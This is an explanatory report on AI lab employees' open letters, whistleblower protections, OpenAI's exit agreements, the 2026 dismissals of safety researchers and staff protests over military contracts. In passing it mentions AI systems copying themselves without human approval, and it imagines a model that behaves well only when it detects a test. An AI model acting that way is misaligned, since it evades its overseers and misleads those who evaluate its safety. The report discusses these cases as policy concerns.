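A week before Newsom signed SB 53, scientists, politicians and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval. At least two signatories held senior jobs at rival labs: Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

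Red lines rule out particular uses or behaviours, so a lab could respect all of them and still make its models more capable as fast as it liked. The call was therefore closer to regulation than to pacing, although a ban on AI that improves itself without human control would also pace development.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went much further than its 2023 letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement is not addressed to anyone, but only governments could enforce a prohibition.

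More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it, and the institute later counted 134,015. Neither figure shows how many signers were lab staff. No government adopted the prohibition.

The superintelligence statement is more demanding than the July 2026 statement, but it also gives conditions for lifting the restriction, though these would be hard to measure. The July 2026 signatories left it to others to set the conditions for slowing down and for speeding up again.

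### What was new in July 2026

The table compares the earlier appeals with the July 2026 statement. The staff counts include only people whose employers are known, so they understate the real numbers for the earlier appeals, perhaps by a lot.

| Appeal | Did it ask governments to act? | Did it seek to limit the pace of AI? | Known current lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Only if the labs did not pause | Yes | At least 1 |
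| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | No | At least 3 |
| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | Yes, California | No | At least 39 |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Yes, all governments | Mostly no | At least 2 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | By implication | Yes, through a ban | Unknown |
| July 2026 statement | Yes, the United States | It asked for the means to do so | More than 1,100 |

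Some of what looked new in July 2026 had happened before. Employees of several rival companies had signed the SB 1047 letter together, and the heads of three rival labs had signed the extinction statement. The extinction statement, from 2023, had more senior signatories than the 2026 petition, because Altman and Hassabis signed only the earlier one.

Current staff had not signed in such numbers before 2026. OpenAI had 15 known signatories in 2024 and 330 on the first day in 2026, and Meta went from three to 62. The counts are not quite comparable, because the later one includes anonymous signatures and the companies had grown, but neither difference could account for a 20-fold increase.

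Part of the increase at OpenAI probably came from a change in the company's position. In 2024, staff who signed had to contradict a letter that OpenAI had just sent to the bill's author, whereas in 2026 the company endorsed the statement. Each of the 15 signatures from 2024 is therefore better evidence of strong concern than each of the 330 from 2026, but the larger number is better evidence of how common the concern had become.

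This was also the first time a large group of current lab staff had asked a national government to help control the pace of the whole field. Their request was milder than the pause letter's and far less specific than SB 1047. Before then, people outside the labs had asked for a slowdown, and lab staff had asked for rules.

The July 2026 statement's lack of detail made it easier for companies to agree to. It contained no deadlines, audits or fines, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day. The labs had disagreed over SB 1047, which contained all three. Encode Justice, which co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, helped to organise the July 2026 statement under its later name, Encode AI.

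OpenAI's endorsement is limited evidence that it would support binding rules, because in 2024 it supported safe development in principle but opposed SB 1047, the bill that would have required it. Its position on pacing will be much clearer once a legislature proposes a specific limit with a penalty for exceeding it.

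## What can happen to employees who speak out?

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 statement, so most of its signatories risked little by signing. Employees who criticise a lab directly, or tell outsiders what happens inside it, risk much more.

### What holds staff back

Lab staff agree to confidentiality terms when they join. These terms protect trade secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model, but companies often write them broadly enough to cover a failed safety test. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets.

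Much of a lab employee's pay comes as shares that vest, meaning the employee gains ownership of them in stages, usually over four years. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and the company dismisses her after three. She keeps $3 million and loses the $1 million that has not vested. If the company can also take back vested shares from people who criticise it, she could lose the remaining $3 million even after she leaves.

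Many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners whose visas depend on their employer. Someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An engineer with scarce skills would probably find a sponsor in time, but might have to restart part of an application for permanent residence.

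Most American employees work at will, so a company can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The law forbids dismissal for a few reasons, such as discrimination and some kinds of retaliation. But an employee who alleges one of these has to show that it was the company's real reason, which is hard if nobody wrote it down.

Employees can also face less formal pressure. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who later defended SB 1047, on a "chilling effect" among colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Some of OpenAI's leaders had raised fears of retaliation by Sam Altman before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, according to a Washington Post story in Stars and Stripes (2024).

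### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The exit agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested shares.

Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and anyone who declines is no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to reclaim pay that people had already earned.

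Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. According to the New York Times, he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would accept a loss like that, so the silence of other former employees was weak evidence that they had no complaints.

The day after the Vox story, Altman wrote that he was "embarrassed" by the provision and that the company would change the agreement, TechRepublic reported. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so they do not prove that he lied, but he was still responsible for the terms.

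The next day, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

Altman's point that OpenAI had never used the provision is a fairly weak defence. Former staff could not know that the company wouldn't enforce it, and if the threat kept them all quiet, OpenAI would have had no need to.

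The dispute continued after OpenAI dropped the exit terms. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which they considered illegally restrictive (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman what OpenAI was doing to keep its public promises on safety. Employees had also warned that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its latest model, according to Whistleblower Network News.

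### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

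The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models but have only weak duties to tell governments, and no duty to tell the public. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies.

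They asked companies to commit to four principles. The table shows what is publicly known about who adopted them.

| Principle | Who adopted it |
|---|---|
| Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested benefits | OpenAI had dropped its exit terms two weeks earlier. Anthropic promised in October 2024 that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. |
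| Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | OpenAI and Anthropic have internal channels, which is only part of the request. |
| Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets | Anthropic's promise covers part of this. |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No frontier lab is known to have adopted this. |

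OpenAI replied to the letter by pointing to its anonymous integrity hotline and its safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline leaves the company in charge of the complaint. The signatories also wanted to be able to raise concerns with regulators and independent experts. Google and Meta do not appear to have publicly adopted any of the four principles. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only leading lab to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

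Companies understandably resisted the last principle, since an employee might wrongly decide that the internal process had failed, then publish something that helps a rival or a hacker. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee and a company would often disagree about that.

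Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for accusing companies of recklessness without offering many details. Confidentiality is a reasonable excuse, since OpenAI had released former staff from their promises not to criticise it but still required them to keep its secrets. One signatory, William Saunders, gave more detail in September, when he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models (Saunders, 2024).

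### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. California, for example, has long protected employees who tell the government about a suspected breach of a law or regulation, but many of the things that worry lab staff are legal.

An evaluator might find that a new model often behaves well only when it detects a test, and her manager might release it anyway. If no law requires the company to run that test or act on the result, she has no violation to report, whereas an aircraft inspector who found a cracked wing could cite a safety regulation.

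SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

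Employees can report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law also makes it harder for a company to rely on at-will employment to defend a dismissal. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

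The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer who discovers the same danger has to rely on older law, under which any employee can report an illegal act. SB 53 made that law a little more useful by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety plan. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, independent researchers or the public.

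Signing a petition differs from whistleblowing because it does not have to reveal anything secret. California law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which probably protects a person who signs an appeal to the US government. The law would give much less protection to someone who described an unreleased model to a nonprofit.

Employees outside California have weaker protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Companies could not use contracts or compulsory arbitration to remove these rights, and employees who won their case could get their job back with double back pay.

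The bill appears not to have passed either chamber of Congress by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

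OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not say publicly what they were.

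The researchers each gave a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

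They gave more detail on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had given Wang access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing because it had never had an investigation like this one. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, meaning roughly that people can follow the models' reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. He said senior people supported this work and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

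According to one later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert. Another, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), says the company dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. It also says the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages can destroy evidence, but many people who care about privacy use them routinely, so using them is weak evidence of a leak.

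The researchers do not deny that Wang opened the email or that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders, but they deny that any of this was misconduct by the standards of the time. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the rules it says they broke and the dates it adopted them. Knowing whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs would also help. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a real rule, used a minor breach as a pretext, or did some of both.

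OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts that he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. The main official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

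In October 2026, the three researchers were most worried about the effect on the people who stayed. They wrote that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" was now grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to cut back its work with METR, so they asked it to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

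This argument does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Even if all three broke a rule, colleagues who do not know which rule may avoid outside evaluators altogether. That would especially harm any pacing mechanism that relies on embedded evaluators, who need staff to talk to them candidly. However, the evidence that colleagues have done this is thin and comes mainly from the three researchers, who have an interest in how people see their dismissal.

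All three had signed the July 2026 statement by name. Wang also commented on the website that "we need to have a real slowdown option", and the three wrote that she had coined the term "pacing". None of this suggests that OpenAI fired them for signing. The company had endorsed the statement, 394 of its employees had signed it by October, and neither side has cited it as a reason for the firings.

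On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Their letter, citing the New York Times, said that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, protecting staff from retaliation would not have been enough, because the company heard the warning and carried on.

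SB 53 may not help the three much. Their work on safety probably made them eligible for its protection, but it does not cover conversations with METR or Redwood Research. They would need to show that OpenAI punished them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to a manager or the authorities, and they do not claim that in their letter.

### What the anonymous signatures show

The 267 anonymous signatures among the first 1,134 on *Pacing the Frontier* were spread unevenly across employers.

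| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

Some of the 267 were probably afraid of their employer. Google, which had the highest share, had not endorsed the statement, and in 2024 it dismissed staff who protested against one of its contracts. But fear of the employer does not explain the rest of the table well. Anthropic's leaders supported the statement and Meta's chief executive opposed it, yet Anthropic's staff were more likely than Meta's to withhold their names.

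The figure for Meta rests on only 11 people, and three more anonymous signatures would have raised it to 23%. Meta employees who were very frightened may also not have signed at all, which would leave mostly confident people on the list. The share of anonymous signatures measures caution only among people who were willing to sign, so it could be low even at the company where staff are most afraid.

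People also withhold their names for reasons unrelated to their current employer. They may want to avoid journalists or online abuse, or worry about a future employer or a visa application. But Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who mentioned in his comment that he is a foreign national, signed by name. The list does not record why anyone chose to be anonymous.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously, compared with 58 of 330 in July 2026. Four people are a tiny sample, but the difference makes sense because the 2024 signatories were accusing their employer of silencing staff, while the 2026 signatories were agreeing with their employer. At least three of the seven people who signed the earlier letter by name, Nanda, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, are also named on the 2026 list, Saunders and Ziegler as Anthropic employees.

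The saved list is from two months before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so it cannot show whether the dismissals made their colleagues more afraid. A petition that OpenAI opposed would be a much better test, especially if far more than 18% of its OpenAI signatories withheld their names.

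## When has staff pressure changed an AI company's decision?

Staff at AI companies have rarely changed an employer's decision, though they have found that easier than changing government policy. In the four best-known disputes, staff mostly got what they wanted at Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023, but failed at Google in 2024. In 2026 they failed to stop Google and OpenAI from signing military contracts, although OpenAI tightened its terms after an outcry.

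### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, staff petitioned management to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work. The petition had 3,000 signatures in April (Belfield), nearly 4,000 in May (Gizmodo, *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract*, 2018) and more than 4,000 by early June (Bloomberg, *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*, 2018). Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees that spring, so roughly 5% signed.

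About a dozen people also resigned. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is unusually direct evidence that the protest influenced the decision. Bad publicity outside Google probably contributed too, but the staff had caused much of it.

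Google met the petitioners' demands only in part. It let the contract expire instead of cancelling it. The AI principles it published that month ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

A much smaller group may also have had some influence. In June 2018, nine respected engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) includes this refusal in its catalogue of protests. In October, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. The principles, the missing feature and the earlier protest could all have contributed.

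Staff gradually lost what they had won. Google later won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth $9 billion, and supplied its Gemini models to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The pledge had lasted almost seven years, a long time in this industry, but Google could withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

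### OpenAI and Sam Altman, 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other outlets gave slightly lower figures while signatures were still coming in.

The signatories wanted the whole board to resign, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to return. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them as saying they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, which was a slightly softer threat than the headlines suggested. The threat was still credible because Microsoft was offering them jobs. They could leave together and keep working on similar models, and the board would be left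 in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Within days OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Brockman came back too, and most of the old directors left, though Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman was still chief executive in December 2026, so this result has lasted better than the one at Google.

Staff were only partly responsible for Altman's return. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors were already working to reinstate him by Sunday, before the letter appeared. The board was also no longer united, since Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, reportedly signed the letter himself (Mobile World Live, *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*). But the investors needed the staff, because their investment was worth little without the people who built the models. The board resisted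 the investors over the weekend and gave way only after almost all the staff had threatened to leave.

This case is also a poor guide to protests about safety or ethics. The staff were defending a popular chief executive and the value of their own shares, which the company's collapse would have destroyed. Many of the same people would be risking that money if they signed a petition to slow the company down.

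### Google and Project Nimbus, 2024

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract reportedly worth about $1.2 billion. The No Tech for Apartheid campaign wanted both companies to drop the contract. In April 2024, some Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them.

Google dismissed 28 people the next day and others the following week, about 50 in all by the campaign's count. Google said they had disrupted their colleagues' work, and the campaign replied that some of them had not taken part. Google did not cancel the contract, which it said was not aimed at weapons or classified military work.

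Any of several differences could explain why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2024. The fifty people in 2024 were about 0.03% of the workforce, though many others may have agreed with them. A sit-in disrupts an office for a day, but the company can have the protesters removed and hire replacements. Google had also grown more willing to punish dissent since 2018. The contract at issue in 2024 was much larger than Maven, which reportedly began at about $9 million, and the war in Gaza divided staff.

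### "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic went to court.

Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a tactic that only works "if none of us know where the others stand". They were trying to solve a collective action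 problem much like the one that makes labs reluctant to slow down alone.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar reported almost a thousand. Even if all the signatories had worked at Google, they would have been only about 0.5% of its staff. The share of OpenAI's staff who signed was probably a few per cent at most. The signatories did not threaten to resign.

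OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day Axios published its count. Some employees objected publicly, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics, resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March the company published tighter wording on surveillance.

On 27 April, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. The next day, Google confirmed that it had signed a classified deal, according to The Next Web. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures.

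The table compares the two contracts. OpenAI's terms are taken from its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and Google's are as reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Neither company has published its full contract.

| | OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
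| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Google must adjust them if the government asks |

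OpenAI's terms look stronger than Google's, mainly because they use "shall not", which creates a duty, while Google's use "should not", which probably doesn't. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee on some kinds of mass surveillance that Google's lacked. But OpenAI's wording on weapons forbids only what existing rules already forbid. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued, as details emerged, that the contract did not deliver the protections OpenAI had claimed. The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had no proof of those protections. OpenAI answers that cleared staff will be involved and that it can verify that the military respects the limits because it supplies the models only through the cloud and runs the safety filters itself, but outsiders cannot check this.

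The amendment is the closest this case comes to a success. It came three days after the deal and addressed data bought from brokers, one of the critics' main complaints. But staff were only some of those critics, and OpenAI presented the change as a clarification of principles it already held. It is impossible to say whether employees, customers or lawyers mattered most.

At Google, it was hard to turn sympathy into a decision. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist, describes spending several months trying to stop the deal. Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if about ten people it could not easily replace were ready to go. One of them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean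 and sent Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight.

Dean publicly backed Anthropic in a court brief, but Turner doubts that he used his position to try to stop Google's own deal. Turner also says that senior managers insisted Google would not sign and did not act on the proposal. This is one participant's account, and Dean may have argued against the deal in private. Turner resigned after Google signed. Dean left in August but has not publicly linked his departure to the deal.

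Another departure followed in October, when research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over current military contracts, not a possible AI apocalypse (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). These departures came months after Google had signed the deal, too late to prevent it.

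### What research on technology workers finds

Belfield's 2020 study attributes the early successes of AI activists to their shared culture as well as their scarce skills. It also suggests that companies selling to the public are easier to pressure than companies with a few large clients. For example, Google is more vulnerable to consumer pressure than Palantir, a contractor that serves governments and big firms. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT fits this idea.

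One of Belfield's examples is the Google walkout of November 2018, when 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout, which was much larger than the protest over Maven, contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff, who could then take their complaints to court. Google would have found that change awkward to reverse.

Belfield chose cases from 2013 to 2019 to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often activism works. They also come from a period when technology companies were hiring quickly. Belfield warned that supporters of military work might become more united than opponents, and by 2026 most of the large companies had signed agreements with the military.

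Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for reports of collective action by technology workers from 2010 to 2020. They found more than 300 cases, of which 25 involved AI. Ten of the 25 were protests against particular contracts.

They also sorted workers' grounds for claiming a say. Some workers were subject to the system themselves, such as delivery drivers whose app sent them the wrong way down one-way streets. Others objected to how a company used the product of their labour, as the Maven petitioners did. A third group cited their close knowledge of a system. In 1986, for instance, computer scientists, including 14 AT&T employees, told President Reagan that the software for his missile defence programme would be too error-prone to trust. The July 2026 signatories mostly made the third kind of claim, because they were telling the government what they had seen inside their companies.

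The catalogue covers only protests that reached the news, mostly in English, and 58% of the actions it lists took place at seven American companies. It therefore misses cases where managers gave way before the dispute reached the news. Its table of AI cases lists the workers' demands but does not record whether they won, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

The outcomes of a few of those cases were mixed. In 2018, 500 Microsoft employees backed a petition to end a contract with US immigration authorities, and in 2019 about 290 opposed a $479 million contract to supply the army with headsets. Microsoft kept both contracts. But in April 2019, 2,556 Google employees demanded that the company remove a conservative think tank leader from its new AI ethics council, and Google scrapped the whole council within days. This cost Google almost nothing, since the council was an unpaid advisory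 body.

In 2020, Microsoft staff asked the company to end its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request but soon barred police from using its facial recognition software. IBM and Amazon announced similar restrictions the same week, during nationwide protests over police violence, so Microsoft might well have done so without staff pressure.

Two newer studies examine what happens to the workers and do not measure how often companies grant their demands. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, interviewed 44 organisers in the United States and found that growing insecurity had pushed technology workers towards unions. Because they interviewed only organisers, their study cannot explain why most staff do not organise. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, used regression analysis and found that protests over social issues made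 labour activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They think that protesting together creates solidarity among staff and conflict with managers.

### What the successes have in common

| | Maven, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 | Nimbus, 2024 | Military limits, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel the contract and refuse military work | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Cancel the contract | Refuse the Pentagon's terms |
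| Staff involved | About 5% signed | 97% signed | About 0.03% dismissed | Under 1% at Google, probably a few per cent at OpenAI |
| Threat to leave | About a dozen resigned | Nearly everyone, with jobs waiting | Little | A few resigned, mostly afterwards |
| Management | Defended the contract, then gave way | Divided | United against the protest | Some senior sympathy, but leaders wanted a deal |
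| Result | Contract not renewed, weapons pledge | Altman reinstated | Dismissals, contract kept | Both companies signed, OpenAI tightened its terms |
| Did it last? | Pledge removed in 2025 | Yes, as of December 2026 | No gain to keep | Too early to tell |

In the OpenAI revolt, staff made a believable threat to leave, the board could reverse its decision in a day, and a director had changed sides. The Maven protest at Google less clearly had these advantages. A dozen resignations could not have hurt a company of 85,000 people, so Google was probably more worried about who might leave next and whether graduates would still want to join. There is also less evidence that Google's leaders were divided, although Dean's pledge that year suggests that some senior people sympathised.

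Asking for one specific decision that the company controls seems to help, because managers can grant it and everyone can see whether they have. But it isn't enough, since the Nimbus protesters asked for something just as specific and didn't get it. Sympathetic managers aren't enough either, since more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter to Pichai in April 2026 and Google went ahead anyway.

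How much a company stood to lose by giving way to its staff may explain the results at least as well. Maven was a small contract, though executives hoped it would lead to bigger ones, and no rival was being punished for refusing similar work. By 2026, Google had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic. It could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A company that refuses alone loses the business to its rivals and doesn't change what the military can do.

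Staff had also lost some of their leverage by then. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had made it harder for staff to organise, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A current DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

These conditions are reasonable guesses about what helps staff pressure succeed, but nobody has tested them. They are based on two clear successes, or four counting the ethics council and the end of forced arbitration. With so few cases, several explanations fit equally well, and researchers mostly hear about disputes that became public.

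If they are roughly right, the July 2026 statement put little direct pressure on the labs. Its signatories had sympathetic managers at OpenAI and Anthropic but did not threaten to leave, and no single employer could grant their request. Staff who wanted to use their leverage would do better to demand something their own company controls, such as access for outside evaluators or a published limit on its internal use of AI.

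Some DeepMind staff are now trying to gain more lasting leverage through union recognition. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a recognition ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. About 1,000 staff in product roles would be eligible. The application came six and a half months after the April letter, the kind of sequence that Tan and colleagues describe. The unions say that management refused to negotiate seriously, while Google says it has acted in good faith.

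A union would be harder to ignore than an open letter, because it would still exist after the news coverage stopped. But compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers only pay, hours and holidays, so Google would not have to bargain with the staff over military contracts even if they win the ballot.

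## What came of earlier petitions by scientists about their own work?

The scientists who built the atomic bomb could not get their petition to President Truman in 1945, whereas Google's staff could get theirs to the managers who made the decision. Biologists did much better in 1974, mainly because they were asking one another to stop. The chemist Linus Pauling petitioned against nuclear tests in 1957, and governments banned most kinds of test six years later, but his petition was only one of many causes.

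### The atomic bomb, 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, run by General Leslie Groves. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, and some staff at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago began to question whether the United States should use its bomb on Japan.

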